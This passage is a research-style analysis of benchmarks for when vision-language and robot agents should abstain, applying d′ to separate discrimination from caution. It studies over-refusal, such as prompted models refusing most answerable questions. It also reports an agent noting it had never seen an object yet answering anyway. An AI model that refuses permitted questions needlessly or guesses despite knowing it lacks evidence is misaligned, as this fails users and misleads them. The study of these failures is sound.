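The labels also need checking. Goyal and colleagues found that about 9% of their questions had the same answer for both images, because annotators disagreed or the worker had picked a poor match. If 9% of abstention pairs had a wrong label, a perfect agent would score only 91%, while a deterministic blind agent would still score zero. Shelton and colleagues answered every question in their dataset by playing through the environment, brought in a second reviewer where the first disagreed with the label, and then removed questions whose two answers were the same.

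With video, the right label also depends on which frames the model receives. If "HP" appears in the recording for half a second but in none of the sampled frames, abstaining is correct for that model.

### Hiding the evidence in a simulated room

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Knowing*, avoid retouching by working in a simulator. They generated 240 indoor scenes and placed a piece of furniture between the camera and a target object. To measure how much of target $T$ remains in view, they compute

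$$r_{\text{vis}} = \frac{|M_{\text{occ}}(T)|}{|M_{\text{ref}}(T)|}$$

where $|M_{\text{occ}}(T)|$ is the number of the target's pixels in the obstructed view and $|M_{\text{ref}}(T)|$ is the number when the simulator leaves out the obstructing furniture. A value below 5% counts as full occlusion. The correct reply to a question about the target's position, depth or size is then "Cannot determine", which is one of the printed options. A question about whether the target is visible still has an answer.

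The partly obstructed views are a useful control. They also have furniture in front of the target, but human reviewers kept only the questions that are still answerable from the view. An agent that abstains whenever furniture obstructs the target will get these questions wrong.

Zhang and colleagues tested eight VLMs on 5,928 questions without training them for the task. The table shows five of the models. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the published precision, the published recall and the 22.0% share of unanswerable questions.

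| Model | Recall | False-alarm rate | Correct answers to answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.6% | 25% | 43.7% |
| Gemini-3.0-Flash | 51.4% | 9% | 63.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42.0% | 14% | 51.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21.1% | 5% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 8.4% | 1% | 66.2% |

Recall is higher than the false-alarm rate for every model, but this alone does not prove that the models used the scene. Questions about visibility always have an answer, so an agent that cannot see the scene could still recognise some answerable questions from their wording. Scoring each question as a pair, once with the target in view and once with it hidden, would remove this advantage, but Zhang and colleagues report averages for each condition.

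They also found that models did well on the visibility questions, yet some rarely abstained even when less than 5% of the target was in view. These models could apparently tell that an object was hidden but still gave answers about its location or size, so poor perception cannot explain their failure to abstain.

The other half of the study uses camera angles that keep two objects in full view but make the smaller one look larger, or make two identical objects look different in size. On these 627 questions, seven of the eight models answered according to the misleading appearance more than half the time. When asked to pick the most informative of five views, GPT-5.4 did so 70.9% of the time. It succeeded only 28.5% of the time when it had to either answer correctly from the misleading view or abstain and then pick the better view.

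These views show that a label can be disputed even in a simulator. The project page for the May 2026 version says the views require abstention. The later version reports abstention separately and does not count it as correct, because a single image can contain enough geometric cues to recover the true sizes.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a test that needs no labels. They used real images of 35 pairs of objects, each from two viewpoints, and asked about the objects' physical sizes. The sizes don't change with the viewpoint, so contradictory answers mean at least one is wrong. GPT-5-mini contradicted itself on 30 pairs and Gemini-2.5-Flash on 23. Abstention tests could similarly change an irrelevant part of the scene and check that the agent keeps its decision.

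### Fine-tuned models on controlled scenes

Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model that Wu and colleagues used. They left its vision encoder unchanged, used LoRA to train small sets of added parameters in the language model, and tested the fine-tuned model on scenes outside the training set. On the occlusion questions, recall rose from 69.3% to 94.7%, and the share of answerable questions the model answered correctly rose from 53.1% to 74.6%.

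Wording is unlikely to explain this result. A blind agent could get perfect recall by answering the visibility questions and abstaining on the other three types, but it would then fail every answerable question of those three types. It could get 74.6% of the answerable questions right only if about three-quarters of them were about visibility. The result is therefore good evidence that supervised fine-tuning can teach a VLM to abstain according to what it sees, at least when the training data contain similar questions both with the evidence in view and with it hidden.

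The evidence is limited because the scenes are still images from one generator and the model picks from printed options. The test split may also be unusual, since the untuned model's recall was 69.3% there but 42.0% in the main benchmark. The fine-tuned model became very cautious on questions about misleading perspectives, abstaining on 86.2%, answering 13.8% correctly and getting none wrong. Those percentages fit a test with only 29 such questions, or a multiple of 29.

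None of these studies gives a pair score for an embodied model trained to abstain. Wu and colleagues show two chosen pairs, Shelton and colleagues do not test abstention, and Zhang and colleagues report averages on still images.

Scoring pairs is harder when the agent explores for itself. If it never reaches the room with the monitor, it should abstain whether or not the letters are visible. *Seeking in Space* (2026) therefore separates answerable questions where the agent had the evidence in view from those where it never found it. GPT-6.1 Terra came closest to declining only when it had not found the evidence. GLM-4.6V declined equally often in both cases, about 30% of the time, as a blind agent would. Two other models, Cambrian-S and Kimi-VL, declined more often with the evidence in view. The comparison is not strictly paired, because the questions whose evidence an agent fails to find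 may differ from the rest. Testing a robot that outputs only movements would require matched runs of the same task.

### Reasons as evidence

An agent that correctly explains why it abstained seems to have understood the problem. Wu and colleagues had people check whether three models' reasons for abstaining matched the actual gap. The reasons were correct in 67.09% of abstentions for Claude, 78.14% for Gemini and 82.71% for GPT-5. None of these models had been fine-tuned on AbstainEQA.

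Checking the models' reasons for abstaining changes how they compare. When prompted to abstain where necessary, Claude had a recall of 86.49%, compared with 76.28% for Gemini and 69.62% for GPT-5. If the correct abstentions that annotators judged came from this comparison, Claude abstained for the right reason on about 58% of the unanswerable questions, Gemini on 60% and GPT-5 on 58%. Claude's lead in recall would then come entirely from abstentions with the wrong explanation.

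However, a model can often infer the reason from the question's wording. Suppose a text-only model always recognises questions about unavailable information, taste and physical actions, and guesses between ambiguous references and false presuppositions for the rest. With equal numbers of each type, it would give the right reason 80% of the time, about as often as Gemini and GPT-5. Wu and colleagues do not report how often a text-only model gives the right reason, so it is hard to tell how far their percentages reflect the use of images.

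Fine-tuning makes the model's reasons for abstaining even less reliable as evidence, because the training targets include them. A model that has seen many targets like "Sorry, which painting do you refer to?" can learn the whole sentence as a template. Wu and colleagues' fine-tuned model may have done this, since it gave the same reply in the room with only one painting. The model also decides to abstain before it gives a reason, so the reason may follow plausibly from the decision without having caused it.

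An agent can also state a reason to decline and then answer. In 37.4% of its episodes in *Seeking in Space*, Claude Opus noted that it had never seen an object but answered anyway. The scoring encouraged this, since declining an answerable question scored zero while a guess might be right. Opus apparently recognised that it lacked information, but nobody could have detected this from its decisions alone.

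An agent's stated reasons are much better evidence when the question stays the same and the scene varies. A test could ask "What brand is the monitor?" in four scenes: one with the brand name in view, one with it hidden, one with no monitor and one with two different monitors. The agent should answer "HP" in the first, say that the brand is not visible in the second, say that there is no monitor in the third, and ask which monitor the user means in the fourth. An agent that relies only on the question's wording gives the same reply each time, so it gets at most one right.

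### What marked frames could add

The frame annotations in AbstainEQA could be used to test whether an agent uses the scene. Annotators marked "Answer Frames", which contain enough evidence to answer a question, and "Cause Frames", which show why a question is unanswerable. Wu and colleagues suggest training agents to retrieve or justify supporting frames before they answer, and a test could measure how well the frames an agent chooses match the marked ones. *Beyond the Destination* (2025) has a related metric for agents that explore, which compares how well an answer is grounded with how reliable the exploration was.

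Pointing to the right frames is weak evidence that an agent abstains because of what the scene shows. For the question about the monitor's brand, the relevant frames show the monitor whether or not the brand name is legible. An agent could learn to pick frames that contain the object in the question and then abstain because of the word "brand".

Removing frames would be a stronger test. If researchers cut the Answer Frames from a recording, the question should become unanswerable, and the agent should switch from answering to abstaining. As a control, they could cut the same number of irrelevant frames, which should leave the agent's decision unchanged. Cutting frames would turn existing recordings into same-question pairs without any image editing. Cutting Cause Frames could sometimes make an unanswerable question answerable, for example by removing every view of two paintings so that only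 the third remains.

The method would not work for every unanswerable question. If a robot has never entered the bathroom, it cannot tell whether the floor is wet, because the recording contains no view of the room. No single frame shows this, so a test would have to add a visit to the bathroom instead of cutting anything.

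## Is the agent only more willing to refuse?

Abstention recall rises when an agent gets better at telling unanswerable questions from answerable ones, but also when it refuses more questions of both kinds. The false-alarm rate helps separate these causes, but when recall and the false-alarm rate both rise, it is hard to judge by eye how much of the gain in recall comes from better recognition rather than more frequent refusal.

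### Separating skill from caution

Signal detection theory measures this with d′ ("d-prime"). The theory assumes that each question leaves the agent with some amount of doubt, and that the agent abstains whenever the doubt exceeds a threshold. It also assumes that doubt follows a bell curve for answerable questions and a second bell curve of the same width, shifted towards more doubt, for unanswerable ones. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is d′.

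If the threshold lies $c$ standard deviations above the peak for answerable questions, then

$$\text{false-alarm rate} = \Phi(-c), \qquad \text{recall} = \Phi(d' - c)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. The function $z$ reverses $\Phi$, so $z(50\%)$ is 0, $z(84\%)$ is about 1 and $z(16\%)$ is about −1. Applying $z$ to both rates and subtracting removes the threshold:

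$$d' = z(\text{recall}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

A more cautious agent has a lower threshold for refusing, so it refuses both answerable and unanswerable questions more often, but its d′ stays the same. An agent that cannot tell the two kinds of question apart refuses both at the same rate and has a d′ of zero, however cautious it is.

The agent in the earlier example, with 60% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate, has a d′ of 0.25 + 1.28, or 1.53. The agent that abstains less often, with 40% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, has a d′ of −0.25 + 1.64, or 1.39. Their F1 scores differ by 15 points, mostly because the second agent abstains less readily.

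The two curves may not have the same width. If they don't, d′ changes somewhat as the threshold moves, so a small difference in d′ between two agents with very different refusal rates means little. d′ also doesn't depend on where an agent's information comes from. A blind agent can have a high d′ if the wording of the questions gives away the label, though a deterministic blind agent would score zero on a paired test.

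### Prompts and fine-tuning on AbstainEQA

Wu and colleagues report precision and recall, from which the false-alarm rates and d′ values below are calculated. AbstainEQA has equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, so the false-alarm rate is recall × (1 − precision) / precision.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B was tested with two prompts. The coarse prompt warns that the question may require abstention and tells the model to decide first whether to respond or abstain. The fine one adds definitions of the five types of unanswerable question and an instruction not to guess.

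| Version of the 7B model | Recall | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 28.6% | 8.6% | 0.8 |
| Untuned, coarse prompt | 75.9% | 57.6% | 0.5 |
| Untuned, fine prompt | 61.9% | 41.2% | 0.5 |
| SFT with images | 83.3% | 10.2% | 2.2 |
| SFT on text only | 86.1% | 13.1% | 2.2 |

The coarse prompt raised recall by 47 points and the false-alarm rate by 49. If it had only lowered the threshold for refusing, a recall of 75.9% would have come with a false-alarm rate of about 46%, but the actual rate was higher. Unequal curves might explain the extra false alarms, but I see no evidence in these figures that the prompt helped the model distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions. The fine prompt led to fewer refusals, both correct and mistaken, and the same d′, so its long list of definitions seems to have changed only the model's caution. Correctness, the score for the content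 of replies, fell from 63.33% to 45.92% with the coarse prompt and 50.22% with the fine one.

Supervised fine-tuning made the agent better at telling unanswerable questions from answerable ones on this test. With the untuned model's d′, a recall of 83.3% would have required refusing about 56% of the answerable questions, but the fine-tuned model refused only 10.2%. Text-only fine-tuning reached the same d′, however, so the wording of the questions was enough to produce the whole gain.

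The prompts had a more extreme effect on HM-EQA, the agent that explores before it answers. Without a prompt, it abstained on 50 of 184 unanswerable questions and 38 of 184 answerable ones, a d′ of 0.2. The coarse prompt raised recall to 81.52% and the false-alarm rate to about 65%. This increased d′ to 0.5, but with 184 questions of each kind, the improvement could easily be due to chance. With the fine prompt, as noted earlier, the agent seems to have refused every question except one, which was unanswerable. Correctness fell from 51.80% to 23.60%. d′ is undefined at a false-alarm rate of 100%, since $z(100\%)$ is infinite, but recall was half a percentage point lower than the false-alarm rate, so the agent showed no ability to distinguish unanswerable questions from answerable ones.

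Larger commercial models behave differently. Wu and colleagues first tested them without either prompt. Recall was 1.04% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 22.19% for GPT-5, 32.09% for GPT-4o and 42.79% for Gemini-2.5-Pro, compared with 91.17% for people. No model abstained on more than 11% of the questions with ambiguous references. With a prompt to abstain where necessary, however, Claude's recall was 86.49% and GPT-5's was 69.62%. Claude's recall was probably so low without the prompt because it treated every question as one it had to answer. Low recall without a prompt is therefore poor evidence that a model cannot recognise an unanswerable question.

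If GPT-5's accuracy of 79.25% comes from the same run as its higher recall, its false-alarm rate with the prompt was about 11% and its d′ about 1.7. That d′ is twice the untuned 7B model's but well below people's. Their recall and accuracy imply a false-alarm rate of about 5% and a d′ of 3.0. So a prompt was not a reasonable remedy for the 7B model, but it can be for a model that distinguishes answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well and whose only problem is that it is set to answer everything.

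### Does reasoning make abstention worse?

Wu and colleagues also compared models that answer directly with "thinking" versions that first write out their reasoning. They conclude that reasoning does not make abstention more reliable, and that the larger thinking models do consistently worse on recall and F1. The comparison looks different when the false-alarm rate is included. The table covers four sizes of Qwen3-VL, a later family from the same developer, and each cell lists the direct version first.

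| Size | Recall | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 23.6% → 25.6% | 11.9% → 8.6% | 0.46 → 0.71 |
| 4B | 27.9% → 27.1% | 6.7% → 6.1% | 0.92 → 0.94 |
| 8B | 33.9% → 27.0% | 7.5% → 5.3% | 1.03 → 1.01 |
| 32B | 31.3% → 21.7% | 4.5% → 2.0% | 1.21 → 1.28 |

In the 32B model, reasoning cut recall by almost ten points, but it also cut needless refusals by more than half, and d′ barely changed. Reasoning seems to have made the larger models more willing to answer without making them worse at telling unanswerable questions from answerable ones. It may have made the smallest model better at this.

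Recall also obscures the effect of model size. Among the direct versions, recall rises and then falls as the models get larger, while d′ rises steadily from 0.46 to 1.21. The 32B model is much better than the 2B model at distinguishing answerable from unanswerable questions, but much of that improvement comes from fewer needless refusals, which recall doesn't measure.

### A benchmark where refusing is always right

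RoboAbstention, the largest test of abstention in robot planners, leaves this question open. Yeke and colleagues released it in May 2026, with 6,069 instructions for 1,250 images from five robotics datasets. Claude Sonnet 4.6 first listed the objects in each image with their sizes, positions and states. Fixed rules then picked out candidates for eight kinds of faulty instruction, and 171 templates turned these into sentences. For example, if the list contained two red bowls, the result might be "pick up the red bowl".

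Given an image and an instruction, six models described what they would do as the robot. GPT-5.4 Mini classified each reply as a plan or an abstention. Its labels matched human labels on 97.5% of 200 replies.

The best untreated model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, abstained on 39.0% of the instructions. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, which Google built for robot planning, abstained on 16.5%, and Qwen 3.5 27B on 9.2%. Across the six models, the abstention rate was 41.3% for instructions that named an object not in the scene and 2.6% for instructions whose description fitted several objects.

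Yeke and colleagues then tried to raise these rates on 1,000 of the instructions.

| Prompt | Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | GPT-5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 18.2% | 15.4% |
| Explicit policy on when to abstain | 90.8% | 88.3% |
| Worked examples | 90.5% | 76.0% |
| Policy and examples | 93.6% | 88.6% |

All 6,069 instructions in the benchmark call for abstention, so a robot that refused every command would score 100%. The study's one executable instruction, to pick up a blue sponge by the sink, appears only as one of the worked examples in the prompt.

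Without controls, there is no false-alarm rate or d′, so the jump from 18.2% to 93.6% could reflect better recognition of faults or only more caution. Suppose that Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 refuses 1% of executable instructions with its default prompt, which would give a d′ of about 1.4. If the new prompt only made the model more cautious, raising refusals of faulty instructions to 93.6% would also raise refusals of executable ones to about 54%. If the model instead refused 5% of executable instructions with the new prompt, d′ would have more than doubled, to 3.2. The published results fit either case. The prompts also describe the eight kinds of fault in the test, with an example of each, so high refusal rates are to be expected even if the model would miss other kinds of fault.

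The same gap affects the finding on reasoning. GPT-5.4 Mini abstained on 14.2% of the instructions when it used no reasoning and on 9.8% at the highest reasoning level. Yeke and colleagues suggest that more deliberation encourages the model to construct workarounds. They may be right, but the Qwen3-VL figures show that recall can fall this much without any loss of discrimination.

Controls would be easy to make, because the pipeline already records what is in each image. For example, "pick up the red bowl" can be carried out when the image contains only one red bowl. "Turn off the monitor", which has a false premise when the monitor is already off, is an ordinary request when the image shows it on. Pairing these controls with unanswerable cases that have the same wording would also reveal an agent that ignores the image.

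Some of the 6,069 labels are also debatable. In 964 of its failures, GPT-5.4 picked one of several plausible targets, such as the block on the right when the user asked for "the wooden block". The user may be happy with any of them. In another 287, it planned to look for an object that was not in view and then continue with the task, which is what many people would want a household robot to do.

### Trained models with answerable questions as controls

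A recent text-only benchmark, without robots, has the controls that RoboAbstention lacks. *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026), published in October, tested language models on 700 answerable and 300 unanswerable questions about Minecraft. For each question, a search system gave the model five passages from the game's wiki as it stood on 31 March 2025. The unanswerable questions concern things that the wiki first described after that date. One asks how many armour points copper horse armour provides, but the passages cover only the leather, iron, gold and diamond versions.

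The same language model wrote the answerable and unanswerable questions, and Thakur and colleagues tested whether a classifier could tell them apart by their wording. They removed the names of wiki pages and trained a TF-IDF classifier on the remaining text. Given one question of each kind, the classifier would rank them correctly 57% of the time, where chance is 50%. Under the bell-curve model, this corresponds to a d′ of about 0.25, compared with 2.2 from text alone on AbstainEQA. With the names left in, the classifier would rank 80% of pairs correctly, partly because an unfamiliar item is a legitimate sign that the answer may be missing.

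They also tested three models that other researchers had trained to abstain, none of them by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone. Trust-Align 3B and 7B were trained to answer only from the supplied documents, using preference optimisation, which makes preferred responses more likely than rejected ones. Abstain-R1 3B was trained with reinforcement learning. The results therefore show what training for abstention can do, but are only indirect evidence about SFT.

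| Model | Correct abstentions | Answerable questions refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 35.7% | about 2% | 1.6 |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 56.4% | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 57.0% | about 4% | 1.9 |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7% | 57.3% | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with Abstain-R1's prompt | 75.7% | 24.1% | 1.4 |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 87.7% | 26.9% | 1.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B, no abstention training | 83.3% | 4.3% | 2.7 |

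The d′ values are again calculations, and the two base models' refusal rates with the standard prompt are calculated from the models' published accuracy.

Trust-Align 3B shows how misleading recall can be. Its correct abstentions rose by more than 50 points over the base model, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions, and its d′ fell. Its training explains some of this, because Trust-Align taught the model to decline whenever the documents lack the answer, while this benchmark also accepts answers from memory. But the search system found the source passage for 91.0% of the answerable questions, so missing passages should account for refusals on no more than about 9% of them.

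Abstain-R1 shows a similar trade, but most of it comes from the prompt template. The template alone raised the untrained base model's correct abstention from 35.7% to 75.7% and made it refuse about a quarter of the answerable questions. With the same template, training raised correct abstention by another 12 points, to 87.7%, and needless refusal by fewer than three points. Training therefore improved discrimination somewhat, although the gain is small compared with the base model's d′ of 1.6 with an ordinary prompt.

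Thakur and colleagues conclude that the three trained models move along the existing trade-off between abstaining and answering rather than improve on it. They compared these models with 40 configurations of 27 others. None had a higher rate of correct abstention than any of the trained models, but Gemini 2.5 Flash matched Abstain-R1's 87.7% while attempting more of the answerable questions, 78.7% compared with 73.1%. Gemma 4 31B needed no training for abstention, though it had an unusual advantage because it had also checked the questions during construction. Across the 27 models, release date had no significant association with correct abstention. Qwen3.5 27B, a 2026 model, abstained correctly on only 15.6% of the unanswerable questions with thinking turned on.

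Part of that low figure comes from how the benchmark scores denials. If a model replies that copper horse armour is not a recognised item, the reply counts as a failure, because the model has no grounds to rule the item out. When the models had no passages to read, thinking reduced correct abstention by an average of 14 points across 13 models, and more than half of the lost abstentions became denials of this kind. AbstainEQA, by contrast, counts pointing out a mistaken assumption as abstention. A robot has grounds to say "There is no teddy bear on the bed" if it has seen the bed, but not if it has never entered the bedroom.

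### What a needless refusal costs

Refusing more often can still be worthwhile, even with no gain in discrimination, if wrong answers do enough harm. Let $\pi$ be the share of questions that are unanswerable, $C_w$ the cost of answering one of them anyway and $C_r$ the cost of refusing a question the robot could have answered. A change that raises recall by $\Delta R$ and the false-alarm rate by $\Delta F$ pays off when

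$$\pi \, \Delta R \, C_w > (1-\pi) \, \Delta F \, C_r$$

If 32.4% of questions are unanswerable, as in the survey by Wu and colleagues, the coarse prompt would lead the 7B model to refuse about 15 more unanswerable questions of every 100 questions asked, and about 33 more that it could have attempted. The prompt is therefore worth using only if an unfounded answer is more than about 2.2 times as harmful as a needless refusal. If only 10% of questions were unanswerable, an unfounded answer would have to be more than 9 times as harmful.

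Once an unfounded answer is more than about 3.7 times as bad as a needless refusal, a robot that never answers does better than the prompted model, so the prompt is the best choice only between this ratio and the lower one. A robot that discriminates this poorly should probably not be answering high-stakes questions, such as whether a floor is wet, and the extra caution makes it tiresome on low-stakes questions, such as those about sofas. Prompting GPT-5 gives a much better trade-off. Even if GPT-5 had refused no answerable questions without the prompt, the prompt would be worthwhile once an unfounded answer is about half as bad as a needless refusal.

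These calculations count every refusal of an answerable question as an equal loss, which overstates the damage when the answer would have been wrong. Thakur and colleagues report that Trust-Align 3B declined 395 answerable questions, on which its base model scored 43.2% for accuracy, so refusing them lost less than half of the possible score. But the base model averaged 49.1% on all answerable questions, so the ones Trust-Align refused were only slightly harder than average.

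The harm a refusal does also depends on what the user does next. If the robot asks "Which painting do you mean?", the user loses a few seconds. But if an elderly user asks whether the bathroom floor is wet and the robot declines to answer, although it has just seen the floor, she may go and check, and face the same risk of slipping that the refusal was supposed to avoid. If the robot could offer to go and look, she would not need to.

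Failing to abstain also wastes time. When Wu and colleagues gave an exploring agent unanswerable questions about the same target objects as answerable ones, it processed 43% more frames on average and reached its target in 61.41% of cases instead of 77.17%. Refusing early avoids a useless search when no amount of looking can settle the question, but it loses the answer when searching one more room would have been enough.

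The user's instructions could set a different threshold for each kind of question, but this only works if the robot's doubt is informative. With the coarse prompt, about 39% of the 7B model's refusals on a typical mix of questions would be justified, so a user would soon learn to ignore them.

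## Does learned abstention carry over to new kinds of question?

AbstainEQA's five types do not cover every reason a question can be unanswerable. For example, if a user asks the time in a house where the kitchen clock shows three and the hall clock shows five, the robot has conflicting evidence. Nobody can list every such case in advance, so a robot has to recognise kinds of unanswerable question that were not in its training examples.

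### Four kinds of novelty

A test can be new in several ways, and success means something different in each case.

| What is new | Example | What success rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Which person set the vase on the table?" after training on "Who put the vase on the table?" | Memory of the exact sentence |
| Scene | The same types of question about a house absent from training | Memory of particular rooms |
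| Dataset | Questions that other people wrote about other videos | Dependence on one group's habits of phrasing |
| Type | Ambiguous references, after training on the other four types | An ability limited to the kinds of gap in the training examples |

A model that uses only the text of the question could pass the first three tests. Changing the scene doesn't affect its answers. Paraphrases usually keep the words that suggest a question is unanswerable, or replace them with close synonyms. A new dataset is harder, but questions about past events will still often begin with "who", and questions of taste will still mention beauty or comfort.

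If a type of unanswerable question is left out of training, the agent can't learn to recognise it from the words that usually mark it. Abstaining more often in general can still raise recall on that type, so the test also needs to measure how often the agent abstains on answerable questions about the same scenes.

Some studies report gains on tests that, by design, include none of these four changes. *PassiveQA* (Baidya, 2026) used SFT to raise a text model's abstention recall from 13.3% to 58.1%, but the test questions came from the same four datasets as the training questions. The result shows that the model learned something beyond the individual training examples, but not how well it would do on a new dataset.

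### Leaving out one type at a time

AbstainEQA has about 327 original questions of each type, which is enough for a leave-one-type-out test:

1. Remove one type, such as ambiguous references, from the training data, along with all its paraphrases.
2. Fine-tune the model on the other four types and an equal number of answerable questions, using only some of the scenes.
3. In the remaining scenes, measure recall on the missing type and the false-alarm rate on answerable questions.
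4. Repeat the procedure for each of the other types.

The recall on a missing type $k$ needs two reference points: the untuned model's recall on that type, $R_k^{0}$, and the recall of a model trained on all five types, $R_k^{\text{all}}$. If $R_k^{-k}$ is the recall of the model trained without type $k$, the share of the gain that carries over is

$$T_k = \frac{R_k^{-k} - R_k^{0}}{R_k^{\text{all}} - R_k^{0}}$$

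For example, untuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B abstains on 10.6% of the questions with ambiguous references. If training on all five types raised this to 80%, and training on only the other four raised it to 45%, about half of the gain would carry over. The comparison is fair only if the models have similar false-alarm rates, so researchers may need to adjust the refusal probability above which a model counts as abstaining.

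Unavailable information is a poor choice for the question type to leave out of training. The untuned model already abstains on 83.4% of these questions, so there is little room for improvement, and high recall after training would be almost no evidence that learned abstention carries over.

The test also needs a text-only model trained with the same question type left out. The answerable questions come from OpenEQA, so a model could learn to recognise their style and abstain on everything else. It would then do well on every left-out type without looking at a scene.

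The types also overlap. A question about the contents of a closed box counts as an actionability limitation, but one about an object hidden behind a chair counts as unavailable information. Wu and colleagues trace both types to the agent's limited sensing. They trace ambiguous references and questions of taste to problems in interpreting the user's words, and false presuppositions to both causes. A stricter test would therefore leave out both sensing types together.

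Wu and colleagues did not run a leave-one-type-out test. *Semantic Flip* reports a related experiment that leaves exactly those two sensing types out of one part of its training data, but it trains a small classifier rather than fine-tuning the VLM.

### Making unanswerable pairs from answerable ones

The method starts from questions that a video does answer, and breaks the match between the two in one of two ways.

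One way to create an example labelled "abstain" is to rewrite the question. A language model receives the question as text, with an instruction to make its main noun ambiguous, add a false premise or ask about a matter of taste. The new question is then paired with the original video. The other way is to keep the question and change the video. One program finds the object that the question names, another locates it in each frame, and a third paints over it. The main experiment in the appendices uses 3,303 rewritten questions but only 198 altered videos.

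The VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, stays frozen, meaning that training leaves its parameters unchanged. It turns each question $q$ and video $v$ into a list of numbers, $\phi(q,v)$, and a small three-layer network $\pi_\theta$ turns that list into a score between 0 and 1:

$$g(q,v) = \pi_\theta(\phi(q,v))$$

The agent abstains when the score exceeds 0.5. Training adjusts only $\pi_\theta$, so the VLM's answers stay the same when the agent does not abstain.

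The test has 190 answerable and 190 unanswerable questions from the HM3D part of AbstainEQA. The table below reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and the share of answerable questions on which the agent does not abstain.

| Method | Recall | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always abstain | 100% | 100% | 50.0% | 0.667 |
| 32B model, coarse prompt | 89.5% | 75.8% | 56.8% | 0.675 |
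| 7B model, fine prompt | 94.2% | 77.4% | 58.4% | 0.694 |
| Trained gate | 81.6% | 47.9% | 66.8% | 0.711 |

The main text presents 0.675 as the best F1 from a prompted model, which gives the gate a lead of 3.6 points. But a smaller prompted model in the appendix scored 0.694, which cuts the lead to 1.7 points. F1 overstates how well both prompted models perform, because they refused about three-quarters of the answerable questions. The gate leads by at least eight points in balanced accuracy. It does distinguish unanswerable questions from answerable ones, but it still refuses nearly half of the answerable questions.

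### A structural signal?

The instructions for rewriting questions mention three of the five types. The gate's recall on the other two is therefore a test of transfer.

| Type of question | In the rewriting instructions? | Abstentions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference dependence | Yes | 34 of 37 | 92% |
| Information unavailability | No | 33 of 37 | 89% |
| False presupposition | Yes | 37 of 42 | 88% |
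| Referential underspecification | Yes | 25 of 36 | 69% |
| Actionability limitation | No | 26 of 38 | 68% |
| Answerable | – | 91 of 190 | 48% |

*Semantic Flip* concludes that the gate learns "a structural abstention signal rather than category-specific lexical cues". The gate did nearly as well on the two missing types (79% combined) as on the others (83%), so its success does not depend on having an example of each type. The false-alarm rate makes this result look less impressive, because a gate that abstained on 48% of all questions, regardless of type, would still have a recall of 48% on both missing types.

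For actionability limitations, the gap between 68% and 48% is about 20 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 37 points. Learned abstention probably carries over to this type of question to some extent, but the transfer could be slight, and d′ is only about 0.5.

The gap for unavailable information is much larger, but much of it comes from the frozen model that supplies the gate's input, which could already recognise this type of question. The untuned model's d′ on these questions was about 2.3 in the tests by Wu and colleagues, compared with 1.3 for the gate. The two tests used different parts of AbstainEQA, so the comparison is rough, but the gate seems to distinguish these questions less well than the model's own replies do.

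Wording could explain much of the rest. The language model that rewrites the questions has no access to the video. If it turns "What colour is the sofa?" into "What colour is the thing in the corner?", the new question is ambiguous when the corner holds several things but answerable when it holds only a lamp. The label is "abstain" either way. A filter then discards any rewrite that doesn't match a preset wording pattern for its type, so every remaining rewrite has wording typical of its label. One author checked a random 5% of the rewrites for obvious failures, such as questions that were still answerable, and passed more than 92% of that sample.

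The gate can still learn this shortcut when the VLM is frozen, although *Semantic Flip* suggests that freezing lowers the risk. $\phi(q,v)$ encodes the question's words as well as the scene, and the gate can use either. The answerable training questions also come from the same source as the answerable test questions, so the gate could learn their style and treat departures from it as signs that a question is unanswerable.

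A question-only gate would show how much the wording contributes. To build one, researchers could run the same questions through the frozen model without any video and train the same small network on the result. This control appears in neither the main text nor the appendices. If it also reached a balanced accuracy of about 67%, the claim of a structural signal would have little support.

The altered videos are the only training examples that discourage the model from deciding by a question's wording alone, because the same question appears once with the object in view and once with it erased. They made little difference. In a rerun of the released code, adding all 198 raised correct abstentions from 142 to 172, but also raised false alarms from 72 to 104. F1 rose by about 3.5 points and balanced accuracy fell by half a point.

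The rerun also included a variant in which the language model was told only to make the question unanswerable, without mentioning types. Its balanced accuracy was 71.8%, compared with 67.9% for the version with three named types. Describing the types in advance was apparently unnecessary, which is encouraging for questions that nobody anticipated. However, the variant has no results by type, and the language model may well have produced the familiar types unprompted.

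### Refusing to name a place

The same paper introduces SpaceReject, a test for robots that reply with a location. When a user asks where something is, the robot finds coordinates from its recorded video and may then guide the user there, so an unfounded reply can send someone to an arbitrary spot.

The gate was trained on recordings of a corridor, a laboratory and a cafeteria, then tested on new scenes in a lobby, an outdoor walkway and a street. The test had 135 answerable questions and 135 unanswerable ones. Of the unanswerable questions, 68 were about objects that never appear, such as a seminar room's printer, and 67 were about properties that a camera cannot record, such as a laboratory's temperature.

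| Method | Recall | False-alarm rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best prompted check, no training | 96.3% | 20.7% | 0.887 |
| Gate trained on altered videos only | 63.9% | 19.1% | 0.687 |
| Gate trained on rewritten questions only | 93.6% | 3.6% | 0.949 |
| Gate trained on both | 94.7% | 3.4% | 0.956 |

An F1 of 0.956 is far above the 0.711 on AbstainEQA, but the answerable and unanswerable questions in this test come from different sources and are probably worded differently. The answerable questions come from an existing dataset, SpaceLocQA, while the language model Claude drafted the unanswerable ones from written descriptions of the scenes. Every answerable question asks for a place, so a gate given only the question could reject "What is the temperature of the lab?" just because it asks for something else. If the other 66 questions of this kind are similar, half of the unanswerable questions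 could be rejected without the video.

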